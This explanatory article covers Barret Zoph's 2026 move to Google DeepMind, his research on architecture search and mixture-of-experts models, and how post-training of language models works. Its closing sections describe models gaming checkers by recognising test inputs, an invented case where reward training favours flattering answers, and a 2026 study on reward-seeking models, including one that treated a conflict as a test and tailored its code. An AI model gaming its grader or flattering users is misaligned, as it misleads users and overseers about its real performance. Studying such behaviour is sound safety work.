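# Barret Zoph's move to Google DeepMind as Vice President of Research

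## The appointment and what was announced

On 26 August 2026, the artificial intelligence researcher Barret Zoph announced on X that he was joining Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat (2026) gave his new title as Vice President of Research in a short Reuters report, *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google*. Zoph first became known at Google for algorithms that design neural networks, and he later ran the OpenAI team that turned its language models into products such as ChatGPT.

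The move was in a sense a return for Zoph, who had spent his first six years in the field at Google Brain, one of the two research groups that Google later combined to form Google DeepMind. He then worked at OpenAI and at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up he founded with OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati and others, before returning to OpenAI for five months.

*被开除的Thinking Machines CTO，又离开OpenAI回谷歌了* (2026), an article from 机器之心, a Chinese outlet that follows AI research, paraphrases Zoph's post in detail. Zoph wrote that his AI career had started in the Google Brain Residency, a programme that brought people new to machine learning into the group, and that he would now focus on reinforcement learning and post-training. He said Google had everything it needed for lasting success in AI and promised more news later. The people who congratulated him under the post included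 Thang Luong, who leads Google DeepMind's Superhuman Reasoning team, and Jason Wei, a researcher known for "chain of thought", a technique in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

Google spokesperson Thomas Schoenfelder said that the company looked forward to having Zoph back and to his bringing his expertise in reinforcement learning and post-training to the Gemini team. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 had reported the comment by the morning of 27 August in China (the evening of the 26th in California), in *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发* (2026). Schoenfelder's one-sentence welcome doesn't indicate how much authority Zoph will have, but it agrees with Zoph's post about the subject of the job and adds that he will work on Gemini.

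Google formed Google DeepMind in April 2023 by merging Google Brain, its in-house deep-learning group, with DeepMind, a London laboratory it had bought in 2014. Fortune (2023) took the merger as a sign that Alphabet, Google's parent company, wanted its AI researchers closer to the rest of the business. Alphabet had already announced that it would stop counting DeepMind among its "Other Bets", the speculative ventures whose results it reports separately. The merged laboratory develops Gemini, a family of general-purpose AI models that Google builds into its chatbot, search engine and tools for programmers.

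Laboratories train such a model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest, the model learns to predict text and other data, and in doing so picks up languages, facts and considerable skill. The pre-trained model is not yet much use for answering questions. Given a question, it may well write three more, because questions often follow one another in text such as quiz sheets. Post-training covers the later steps, which turn the pre-trained model into an assistant that answers questions or an agent that carries out tasks.

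Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by scoring its attempts. Each attempt receives a number called a reward, and the system becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. A model learning to program might write a function and receive a reward when the function passes a set of tests. RL is much older than chatbots, and Zoph used it at Google Brain to search for neural network designs. Laboratories now rely on it heavily in post-training, so the two fields in the announcement overlap a good deal. Neither Google's comment nor 机器之心's paraphrase of the post mentioned pre-training.

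### Zoph's posts since 2016

Zoph took a computer science degree at the University of Southern California, where he also did research on machine translation at the university's Information Sciences Institute. He went from there to Google Brain. His posts since then are:

| Period | Employer | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2022 | Google Brain | Resident, later Staff Research Scientist |
| September 2022 to autumn 2024 | OpenAI | Vice President of Research (Post-Training), by the end |
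| October 2024 to January 2026 | Thinking Machines Lab | Co-founder and chief technology officer |
| January to June 2026 | OpenAI | Vice President and General Manager, Enterprise |
| Announced 26 August 2026 | Google DeepMind | Vice President of Research |

The order of these jobs is not in doubt, though the exact months wobble from one account to the next. 机器之心 put his first move to OpenAI in September 2022, and so did CEO Insights India's *OpenAI Brings Back Barret Zoph to Lead Enterprise Push*, a business magazine's report from early 2026. IT之家 has August. IT之家 also has him announcing his departure from Google on 26 September 2024, which must be a slip for OpenAI, since he had left Google two years before. (机器之心 dates that announcement to the 25th. The time difference between California and China probably accounts for the extra day.)

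On *Barret Zoph*, the home page of his personal website, Zoph described himself as a VP of Research (Post-Training) at OpenAI and, before that, a Staff Research Scientist at Google Brain. His profile at Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, has the same titles in nearly the same words, so it probably reuses his own text and adds little independent confirmation. It is harder to tell when he became a vice president. The last-update date on his home page is February 2023, five months after he arrived at OpenAI, but people often edit such pages and forget to change the date.

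CEO Insights India dates Zoph's start at Thinking Machines Lab to October 2024, which fits with his leaving OpenAI that autumn and is some months before the company's public launch in February 2025. He was there until 14 January 2026, when Murati announced that the company had parted ways with him, for reasons that are still in dispute. His time there was therefore fifteen months, or eleven counting from the launch. The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google* gives it as "roughly eighteen months", which is too long for either starting date. The writer may have confused it with the time between the launch of Thinking Machines and the Google announcement, which was about eighteen months and during which he had three employers. The article's headline also puts his return to Google "six years and two startups later", but he had been away for four years, after spending six at Google Brain.

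Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat made a more consequential mistake about Zoph's previous job, writing that he was coming to Google after serving as Vice President of Research at OpenAI. That was his title the first time he worked there. When he returned in January 2026, OpenAI put him in charge of its business with corporate customers. 机器之心 gave his title as vice president and general manager of that business, although the same article repeats the Reuters version a few paragraphs earlier. Field, in *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months*, a June 2026 report for The Verge, called him the company's head of enterprise AI sales. CEO Insights India described the job similarly, citing a report by The Information, a technology news site, on an internal OpenAI memo. Since all three accounts point to a commercial post, the likeliest explanation for the Reuters wording is that it repeated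 his old title.

Zoph had spent the first half of 2026 running a sales operation, and his last job with post-training in its title had ended in the autumn of 2024. He presumably followed the field in the meantime, and he must have stayed fairly close to it as chief technology officer of a start-up that trains models. Still, Google was bringing him back into research, whereas the mistake in the Reuters item makes it look as if he moved from one research vice-presidency to another at a rival firm.

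Zoph left OpenAI for the second time in June. According to 机器之心, The Verge reported his departure on 19 June, OpenAI confirmed it, and Zoph said goodbye to colleagues on the company's internal chat. 机器之心 says the reason he left is unknown. On 23 June, Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) also listed him among the researchers then changing employers. His post about Google came about ten weeks after The Verge's report.

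### The remit, and what is still private

The Next Web said of the new job that there was "no published remit, no team named", and that neither side had commented beyond the announcement. It was wrong about the remit. Zoph had named reinforcement learning and post-training in the announcement, and Schoenfelder had named the same two fields and linked them to Gemini. The mistake may have come from relying mainly on the Reuters item, which gives Zoph's new title and his six years at Google Brain but not his stated focus or Google's comment.

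The Next Web also concluded from the supposed silence that Google hired Zoph to hold the research side of the laboratory together while the rest turns towards products. It describes his work as mostly neural architecture search (using an algorithm to design a network's structure) and large-scale model training, and argues that he is therefore suited to foundations rather than applications. That description fits his years at Google Brain well enough, but it leaves out that he ran post-training at OpenAI, the job that made him valuable to a company trying to improve its chatbot. Post-training is where a laboratory decides how its model answers, which tools it can use and what it refuses to do, so a post-training job on Gemini is about as close to the product as research gets. His title does include "research", though, and RL has plenty of open problems he could work on without thinking about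 next quarter's release. But nothing that Zoph or Google said in August suggests that he is there to protect research from product demands.

The Next Web was half right about the team. Schoenfelder named the Gemini team, but Gemini is the laboratory's central project and a great many people work on it. Zoph may be running all of its post-training, or one part of it, or he may be a senior researcher with few people under him. The title "Vice President of Research" would fit any of these roles, because Google has many vice presidents and the title does not come with a fixed number of staff. Zoph's old home page lists what his team at OpenAI covered: alignment, tool use, evaluations, ChatGPT, search and multi-modality (work on images and sound as well as text). Google gave no such list for his new job.

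It is also not public whom Zoph reports to, though companies sometimes disclose this. When he went back to OpenAI in January, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026) reported that he would answer directly to Fidji Simo, the executive who announced his return. Google DeepMind's leadership had changed three weeks before he arrived. Nusca (2026) wrote in Fortune's technology newsletter that Demis Hassabis gave up the post of chief executive to become chairman, and that Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Zoph presumably works below Kavukcuoglu, but it is unclear how many managers, if any, are between them.

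Zoph's start date is unclear. Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat wrote on 26 August that he "will join", while the full headline of TechCrunch's *Barret Zoph, the Thinking Machines co-founder ousted before joining OpenAI* describes him as "now at Google". Either phrase could be loose wording, and neither comes with a start date.

It is also unclear whether Zoph came to Google alone. Neither Reuters nor IT之家 named anyone moving with him, though IT之家 mentioned that he had moved in January with Luke Metz, another co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, and Sam Schoenholz, a member of its founding team. All three had worked at OpenAI before the start-up existed. Post-training a large model takes a team, and a manager who brings people he has worked with before can get started sooner because he already knows what they are good at.

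The Next Web noted that nobody had confirmed a figure for Zoph's pay. It wrote that packages at this level are reported in the tens of millions and that companies almost never disclose them. That range describes senior AI researchers in general, and Zoph's pay could be well above or below it.

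## Zoph's research at Google Brain, 2016 to 2022

Zoph became known at Google Brain for two lines of work. In 2016 and 2017 he used reinforcement learning to design neural networks automatically. In 2021 and 2022 he worked on very large language models in which each word passes through only a small part of the network. Earlier, as a student, he had researched machine translation with Kevin Knight and others. 机器之心 calls their paper on languages with little training text his first widely cited paper.

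### Designing networks with reinforcement learning

A neural network's architecture specifies how many layers it has, their types and widths, and how they connect. In 2016 experts mostly designed architectures by hand. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used another neural network to design them. Zoph was then still a resident at Google Brain, where his co-author, Quoc Le, also worked.

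In their method, a small network called the controller outputs an architecture as a string of choices. For an image network, these include the height, width and number of the filters in each layer (a filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image). The system builds the network that the string describes, trains it, and measures its accuracy on examples held back from training. It then uses that accuracy as a reward to adjust the controller's parameters slightly, and the process repeats.

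Ordinary training works by calculus: it finds how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves them all in the helpful direction. That fails here, because accuracy comes out of a whole separate training run and has no usable derivative with respect to the controller's parameters. Zoph and Le therefore used a policy-gradient rule from 1992 called REINFORCE, which needs only the reward itself:

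change in θ ∝ (1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇θ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; θ) × (Rₖ − b)

Here θ is the controller's parameters, m is the number of architectures in a batch, aₜ is the t-th choice in an architecture, and Rₖ is the accuracy of the k-th trained network. The gradient term gives the direction to move θ to make a choice more likely. The baseline b is a moving average of earlier accuracies. Choices become more likely if their network's accuracy is above this average and less likely if it is below.

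Without the baseline, the rule would still be right on average, but very noisy. Accuracies are always positive, so the rule would raise the probability of every sampled choice, only by less for bad ones. Distinguishing good choices from bad would take a great many samples, and each sample requires training a network.

A single step looks like this, with invented numbers. Suppose the controller has one choice to make, a filter width of 3, 5 or 7, and the baseline is 0.90. It draws 5, and the resulting network reaches an accuracy of 0.94, which is 0.04 above the baseline. The controller gets its probabilities from three scores through the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. For softmax, the gradient with respect to the scores is 1 − p for the chosen option and −p for each of the others. With a step size of 10 (far too large in practice, but it makes the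 effect visible), the update is:

| Filter width | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 10 × 0.04 × (−0.50) = −0.20 | 0.41 |
| 5 (drawn) | 0.30 | 10 × 0.04 × 0.70 = +0.28 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 10 × 0.04 × (−0.20) = −0.08 | 0.19 |

Had the network reached only 0.87, the same arithmetic would have cut the probability of width 5 from 0.30 to about 0.23.

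Zoph and Le tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes. They trained 800 networks at a time on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). After trying 12,800 architectures, they took the best one and tuned its training settings. It misclassified 4.47% of the test images, or 3.65% after they added 40 filters to every layer. DenseNet, a leading hand-designed network, had reached 3.74% in a comparable version and 3.46% in a more refined one, so the search roughly matched human designers. Zoph and Le also contributed to the design themselves, by grouping the layers into blocks of three to keep the search manageable and by adding the extra filters.

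The language result looked stronger. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of text, they searched for a recurrent cell, the unit that language models of the time applied to one word after another. Their cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, against a previous best of 66.0. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. They also put the cell into Google's translation system without retuning anything and gained 0.5 points of BLEU, the standard translation score, which they described as not huge.

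The search used an enormous amount of computing, though accounts of how much differ. Zoph's next paper gives a running time of 28 days on the 800 GPUs, equivalent to about 61 years on a single GPU. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, gives two weeks, or about 31 years on a single GPU. The survey also dates the field's modern revival to the earlier paper, which drew considerable press attention.

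### Cheaper searches, and the case for random search

Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, reduced the computation required by searching for something smaller. They had noticed that good hand-designed networks tend to repeat the same motif many times, so they fixed the overall layout and had the controller design only two small "cells", one that keeps the image the same size and one that halves its height and width. Each cell has five blocks, and each block takes five choices: two inputs, an operation for each input, and a way to combine the results. The controller therefore makes fifty choices, however deep the final network is.

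A cell does not depend on the size of the image either, so the team could search on CIFAR-10 and then stack more copies of the best cell to build a network for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They reused only the cell's design and trained the weights from scratch.

The search took 500 GPUs four days, or 2,000 GPU-days, about an eleventh of the 22,400 the earlier method used. Allowing for the newer GPUs' greater speed, the paper estimates that the new method was about seven times as efficient. (Its footnote mislabels these figures as GPU-hours.) The resulting network, NASNet, classified 82.7% of ImageNet pictures correctly on its first guess. The best published hand-designed network reached 81.5% and needed about a third more computation. An unpublished one, SENet, matched NASNet's accuracy but needed nearly twice the computation. A small version of NASNet for phones reached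 74.0%, three percentage points above its hand-designed rivals.

Within a year, *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018), by Hieu Pham, Zoph, Le and others, reduced the computation much further. All the candidate networks shared one set of weights, so the system no longer trained each from scratch. The search took less than 16 hours on one GPU, more than a thousandfold fewer GPU-hours than before.

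By then other researchers were questioning how much of the gain came from the search. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom of DeepMind, then still separate from Google Brain, tested the language result in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017). They tuned several designs equally hard, including Zoph and Le's cell and the LSTM, a recurrent cell from 1997, and found that the searched cell did not beat the LSTM. At 24 million parameters, the best LSTM reached a perplexity of 58.3 on Penn Treebank, where lower is better, and the searched cell reached 59.7. Some of that gap came from depth, since the best LSTM had four layers and they ran the searched cell with only one. A one-layer LSTM effectively tied with the searched cell at 59.5, but it won clearly on Wikitext-2, a different body of text, by 65.9 to 69.8. Melis and colleagues suspected that the search had fitted its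 cell to Penn Treebank, but said they would need to test deeper versions to be sure.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, made the broader objection. Their baseline draws architectures at random, trains them all briefly, keeps the best quarter, trains those for longer, and so on. On Penn Treebank it reached a perplexity of 56.4, compared with the published 56.3 for the weight-sharing method. On CIFAR-10 its error was 2.85%, compared with 2.89% for the weight-sharing method. The weight-sharing paper had compared its method with a single random architecture, whereas Li and Talwalkar tried more than 300. They also checked twelve recent papers from leading conferences and could not exactly reproduce any of them. Google had not released the search code for Zoph's first two papers on the subject.

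Li and Talwalkar did not rerun the 800-GPU search, so their result applies to later methods derived from it that used less computing power. The result would not have surprised Zoph much. In his 2017 paper's own test, the best architecture found by reinforcement learning beat the best one found by random search by a little over one percentage point on CIFAR-10. The paper described random search as "a difficult baseline to beat" and took the small gap as a sign that the search space was well constructed, since random search does fairly well when most of the available designs are decent.

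Google's reply came from Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, with Le again a co-author. They argued that critics had mostly used small data sets and restricted search spaces. They ran the comparison on ImageNet, in three progressively larger spaces, and required every network to run at about the same speed:

| Possible designs (approx.) | Accuracy, weight-sharing search | Accuracy, best of 250 random designs |
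|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| 10²⁸ | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 10⁴³ | 76.6% | 74.9% |

One run of the search used about as much compute as 15 to 30 random tries, so comparing it with 250 favored random search. The result seems to me to show that directed search beats random search in a big enough space, but not that it beats the designs people already have. Known good designs in the same three spaces scored 76.2%, 76.2% and 76.5%, and Bender and colleagues conceded that some of the gains in earlier papers probably came from better training settings.

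### Sending each token to one expert

Zoph's later work at Google Brain concerned the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer contains a feed-forward network that processes every token separately with the same weights. A mixture-of-experts layer has several such networks, called "experts", and a small router that chooses which ones process each token. This lets the model have many more parameters without much more computation per token.

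Noam Shazeer and others had brought this idea to language models in 2017. They sent each token to at least two experts because they thought a router could not learn to choose between experts without comparing them. In *Switch Transformers* (2021), William Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer found that one expert was enough. Fedus and Zoph contributed equally to the paper.

The router computes a score for each expert and turns the scores into probabilities by softmax. For example, if a token's scores for four experts are 2, 1, 0 and −1, the probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The token goes to the first expert, and the layer multiplies that expert's output by 0.64. This multiplication makes the router's probability part of the output, so ordinary training can adjust the router.

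The hardware requires a fixed number of places at each expert, which the paper calls the expert capacity:

expert capacity = (tokens in the batch ÷ number of experts) × capacity factor

Suppose the batch has eight tokens and the capacity factor is 1.5. Each of the four experts then has room for three tokens. If the router sends four tokens to expert 1, two to expert 2, and one each to experts 3 and 4, expert 1 overflows. Its fourth token skips the layer and passes unchanged to the next one. Five of the twelve places are empty, but the hardware still does the computation for them. Raising the factor to 2 would make room for the fourth token but leave eight places empty.

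A router left to itself can end up sending nearly everything to a few favourites, so the training objective includes a load-balancing loss:

loss = α × N × Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives that expert. Fedus and colleagues set α to 0.01. In the example, the shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. If the average probabilities are 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, the sum is 0.306 and the loss is 0.0122, whereas even routing would give a loss of 0.0100. The loss can be differentiated with respect to the probabilities but not the shares, which are counts. The downward pressure on each probability is proportional to that expert's share, so it is four times as strong for expert 1 as for expert 3 or 4. In the actual experiments, the layers usually dropped fewer than 1% of tokens.

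The paper compares its models with T5, Google's earlier family of dense models, which use all their weights on every token. A Switch model with 64 experts matched the quality of T5-Base in a seventh of the time, on the same hardware and with the same computation per token. The routing change alone made a smaller difference. The fastest Switch model of the basic size took 62.8 hours to reach a fixed quality, while the fastest model that used two experts per token took 68.7 hours.

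Another widely quoted figure, a fourfold speed-up, comes from the team's comparison of T5-XXL with a different, far larger model called Switch-C. Switch-C has 1,571 billion parameters and 2,048 experts in each layer. 机器之心 reports these numbers correctly, rounding the parameter count to 1.6 trillion, and adds that fewer than 3 billion parameters are active for any one token. The paper's table of models doesn't list active parameters, but the dimensions it gives support the claim. Each expert has about 26 million parameters, and one expert from each of the 30 layers, plus the parts that all tokens share, comes to less than 2 billion.

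### Making sparse models stable

Switch-C trained without trouble, but training Switch-XXL was sometimes unstable, meaning that the error suddenly shot up. Switch-XXL has only a quarter as many parameters, but it was harder to train because it does about seven times as much computation on each piece of text. The team stopped before the full million steps, and the half-trained model scored 87.5 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, compared with 89.3 for T5.

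*ST-MoE* (Zoph, Bello et al., 2022) addressed both problems. Zoph, Irwan Bello and Fedus contributed equally, and their coauthors included Shazeer and Jeff Dean. The team traced much of the instability to rounding. To save time and memory, large models store most numbers in a 16-bit format that gets coarser as numbers grow. In the paper's example, a router gives ten options a score of 128 and one a score of 128.5. Rounding removes the half, so the top option's probability falls from 0.142 to 0.091, the same as the others.

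Their remedy, the router z-loss, adds another penalty to the training objective. For each token, the penalty is the square of the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated scores. The token with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1 has a penalty of about 6. Adding 100 to every score raises the penalty to about 10,500 but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The router can therefore keep its scores small, where rounding does little harm, without changing the probabilities.

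In the team's stability study, four of six ordinary runs stayed stable, as did all three with the z-loss. That alone is weak evidence, because if a third of runs fail, three in a row will succeed by chance about 30% of the time. Several other remedies, including added noise and tighter limits on each update, also kept three of three runs stable, but they made the model worse, while the z-loss made it very slightly better. The large model that the team went on to train is stronger evidence. It was trained on 1.5 trillion tokens and used three times as much computation per sequence as the troublesome Switch-XXL.

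Its name, ST-MoE-32B, invites a mistake. The 32 billion refers to the dense model that would need the same computation, and the actual parameter count is 269 billion:

| Model | Total parameters | Experts per sparse layer | Operations per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL (dense) | 11 billion | none | 6.3 trillion |
| Switch-C | 1,571 billion | 2,048 | 0.89 trillion |
| Switch-XXL | 395 billion | 64 | 6.3 trillion |
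| ST-MoE-32B | 269 billion | 64 | 20.2 trillion |

Overfitting partly explained the weak test scores. When Zoph and colleagues trained a sparse model further on a task with only 250 examples, it learned them faster than a dense model did but performed worse on new ones. On a task with more than 100,000 examples, the sparse model did better on new examples too. It also needed smaller batches and a higher learning rate than the dense one. ST-MoE-32B scored 91.2 on SuperGLUE, above the previous best of 90.9 and more than a point above the estimated human score.

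The paper also revised the most distinctive idea in *Switch Transformers*, which was to send each token to a single expert. At larger scale, two experts per token did slightly better than one, and the team now recommended two. The gain was about a twentieth of what tripling the size of a dense model would bring, so it hardly overturns the earlier paper. Where the team could tell what an expert had specialised in, it was mostly things like punctuation, verbs, proper names or numbers, rather than subjects such as law or chemistry. They found no meaningful specialisation in the half of the model that writes the output.

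Zoph left for OpenAI that September. The models he has now returned to work on have since come to use mixtures of experts. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that generation of Gemini, describes the models as sparse mixture-of-experts transformers and cites eight works for the design, including *Switch Transformers* and Shazeer's 2017 paper. It cites *Switch Transformers* again for the training instabilities of such models, and says that Gemini 2.5 made considerable progress on them. The passage does not mention *ST-MoE* or say how many experts process each token or whether Google uses the z-loss. The citations therefore show that the design resembles earlier work and draws on research by several groups, but not how much of Zoph's own recipe is still in use.

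## Post-training at OpenAI, 2022 to 2024

Zoph had mostly worked on the structure of neural networks at Google Brain. In September 2022 he moved to OpenAI, where he worked on post-training, the stage of a model's development that follows pre-training. The company released ChatGPT on 30 November that year.

According to 机器之心, Zoph built ChatGPT's post-training system with OpenAI co-founder John Schulman and others. Schulman probably has the stronger claim to the first version. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, introduced him as the leader of ChatGPT's work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgments of a model's answers supply the reward. An earlier interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, credits him with leading ChatGPT's creation, but Dwarkesh Patel hosts both, so they count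 as one opinion. Zoph had little time to shape the first release, but OpenAI kept revising ChatGPT over the next two years, and by the end he was running the post-training team. He listed the team's work as ranging from alignment and evaluations to search and images, which covers most of what happens to a model between pre-training and release.

On 25 September 2024, Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, announced that she was leaving. Within hours, Zoph and Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, announced their own departures. 机器之心 calls the near-simultaneous exits the most glaring scene in that round of upheaval at OpenAI. Zoph and Murati were soon building a company together, but the shared date doesn't show that they had already agreed to do so.

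Four months later, on 28 January 2025, Zoph and Schulman gave a lunchtime seminar at Stanford called "ChatGPT and the Art of Post Training". The abstract, in Stanford HAI's *John Schulman and Barret Zoph* (2025), outlines a history of ChatGPT from its first prototypes, then the difficulties of training a model to converse, aligning it and deploying it to very many people. It also lists open problems, including factual accuracy and the model's grasp of context. The speaker list gave Zoph's outdated title of vice president at OpenAI. Schulman had moved to Anthropic, a rival lab, and by September 2026 he was chief scientist at Thinking Machines Lab, which Zoph had by then left.

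### Example answers and human comparisons

"The Art of Post-Training" is also a heading in Stanford course slides (2026), which list two steps under it: fine-tuning on instructions, then optimizing for human preferences. RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* adds a third step, reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can verify.

Because a pre-trained model tends to meet a question with more questions, the laboratory first collects prompts with good answers, written by people or by other models, and continues training on them. The model still learns to predict the next token, but now the tokens belong to a helpful reply. For a prompt x and an example answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the training minimizes

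loss = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability the model gives to each token. If an answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11, or about 1.02. Raising any of the three probabilities lowers it.

Fine-tuning of this kind quickly teaches a model the format of a conversation. But the model sees only answers that somebody else wrote, so it gets no feedback on its own answers, and training scores one token at a time. According to RLHF Book, the preference stage adds feedback on whole responses and how they compare, but the best results still need fine-tuning first.

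Human preferences enter through comparisons. The model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. People find this easier than giving each answer a mark out of ten, and they don't need to be able to write the ideal answer themselves. The laboratory then trains a reward model on many such choices. This is usually another language model, altered so that it reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r(x, y). The standard assumption connecting the numbers to the choices is

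P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2, the difference is 1, and the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the choice the person made, so it's 0.31 if they picked A and 1.31 if they picked B. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing, and a reward of 3 has no meaning on its own.

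The reward model scores answers in place of people, and it can score millions that nobody has time to read. But some of its scores are wrong. If the people who made the comparisons tended to prefer long or flattering answers, the reward model will have learned that preference. It may also give much too high a score to answers unlike anything in its training data.

### The penalty for drifting

In the next step the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely, much as Zoph's controller learned to design networks. Left to run, this would find the reward model's mistakes and exploit them. Laboratories therefore also charge the model for moving away from where it started. The objective is to maximize

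E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E[r(x, y)] is the expected reward, π₀ is the starting model (normally the fine-tuned one), and β sets the price of drifting. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σᵧ π(y | x) × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

It is zero when the two models match exactly and grows fast when the new model often gives answers that the old one almost never gave.

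An invented example shows how much depends on β. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model has just two possible answers. The starting model gives a frank answer 95% of the time and a flattering one 5% of the time. The reward model has learned to like flattery, and scores the frank answer 1 and the flattering answer 3. The table gives the value of the objective for several ways the model might behave:

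| Behavior after training | Expected reward | KL | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged: 95% frank | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Always frank | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Always flattering | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 1.50 |
| 72% frank, 28% flattering | 1.56 | 0.28 | **1.28** | 1.42 |
| 26% frank, 74% flattering | 2.48 | 1.66 | 0.82 | **1.65** |

If the model had to settle on one answer, the frank one would win at β = 1 (0.95 against 0.00) and the flattering one at β = 0.5 (1.50 against 0.97). In fact it can mix them, and the figures in bold are the best that any mixture can do. The best mixture has a simple formula:

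π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The flattering answer scores two points higher, which multiplies its odds by exp(2/β), or about 7 at β = 1 and about 55 at β = 0.5. The two answers become equally common when β is roughly 0.68, and with no penalty the model would always give the flattering one.

The penalty depends only on how unusual an answer was for the starting model, not on how good it was. If the rare answer had been excellent and had deserved its score of 3 from the reward model, the penalty would have been the same and would have held back a real improvement. Someone has to choose β, check the resulting answers, and adjust the data or the reward model when the answers go wrong. A manager of post-training is responsible for many such decisions, few of which can be settled with a formula.

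### Tasks with checkable answers

For some tasks, a program can score a model's answers instead of a trained reward model. It can compare the answer to a math problem with the known solution, or run the model's code against tests. The reward is typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a study of how a model's internal features change during RL, used a common RL method called GRPO on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. In GRPO, the model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt's reward is compared with the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, 0.43, which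 gives about +1.7 for each success and −0.6 for each failure. It uses these values to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every attempt's score equals the average and the model learns nothing. The useful problems are the ones a model solves only some of the time. They stop being useful as the model improves, so a laboratory needs a steady supply of harder ones. For agents it also needs environments, which are simulated workplaces with files, tools and an automatic way to check whether the job was done. In Patel's interview, Charlie O'Neill, the head of model training at the AI company Baseten, described transformers plus RL as "basically the current recipe" and spoke of laboratories scaling up these environments.

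The effort is worthwhile partly because a test suite takes very little compute to run and gives the same result every time, whereas a reward model becomes less reliable as the model being trained moves away from the answers the reward model learned on. The case for a strong KL penalty is therefore weaker. A model can also discover solutions that no person demonstrated, since the checker evaluates only the result. Programming is also easy to test, and companies will pay for it. RLHF Book adds that skill at verifiable questions can carry over to more complex work as an agent.

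How far it carries over is the main open question about the approach. In Patel's interview, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the open-model developer Zyphra, imagined a future in which AI becomes extremely good at whatever people put into a benchmark or training environment, but a persistent gap remains between that and the real world. He thought this unlikely because RL already generalizes to some extent in practice. Schulman was more worried about judgment, and said that progress is repeatedly limited by areas where models are weaker or can't check their own work well enough. Good judgment is also hard to write a test for, which is a reason to expect preference training and example answers to stay in use alongside RLVR.

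A program can also exploit a checker, passing its tests by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected outputs without solving the problem. Engineers can patch that trick once they notice it, but it's harder to know what to do about a model that has learned more generally to find out what the checker rewards and supply it.

### Testing whether a model follows its grader

A study from July 2026 tested for that lesson, and one from December examined how training spreads traits in general. Together they explain why a job in RL and post-training is relevant to safety. Neither concerns Gemini or Zoph's work.

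The July study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), came from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research. It calls a model reward-seeking if the model represents its grader (whatever scores its output) and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data mentions a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4.

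A reward-seeking model is normally hard to spot because it behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, someone has to make the model believe that the grader and the developers disagree. Putting this in the prompt doesn't work well, because capable models tend to recognize a test. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, includes a case in which GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code the way the users liked.

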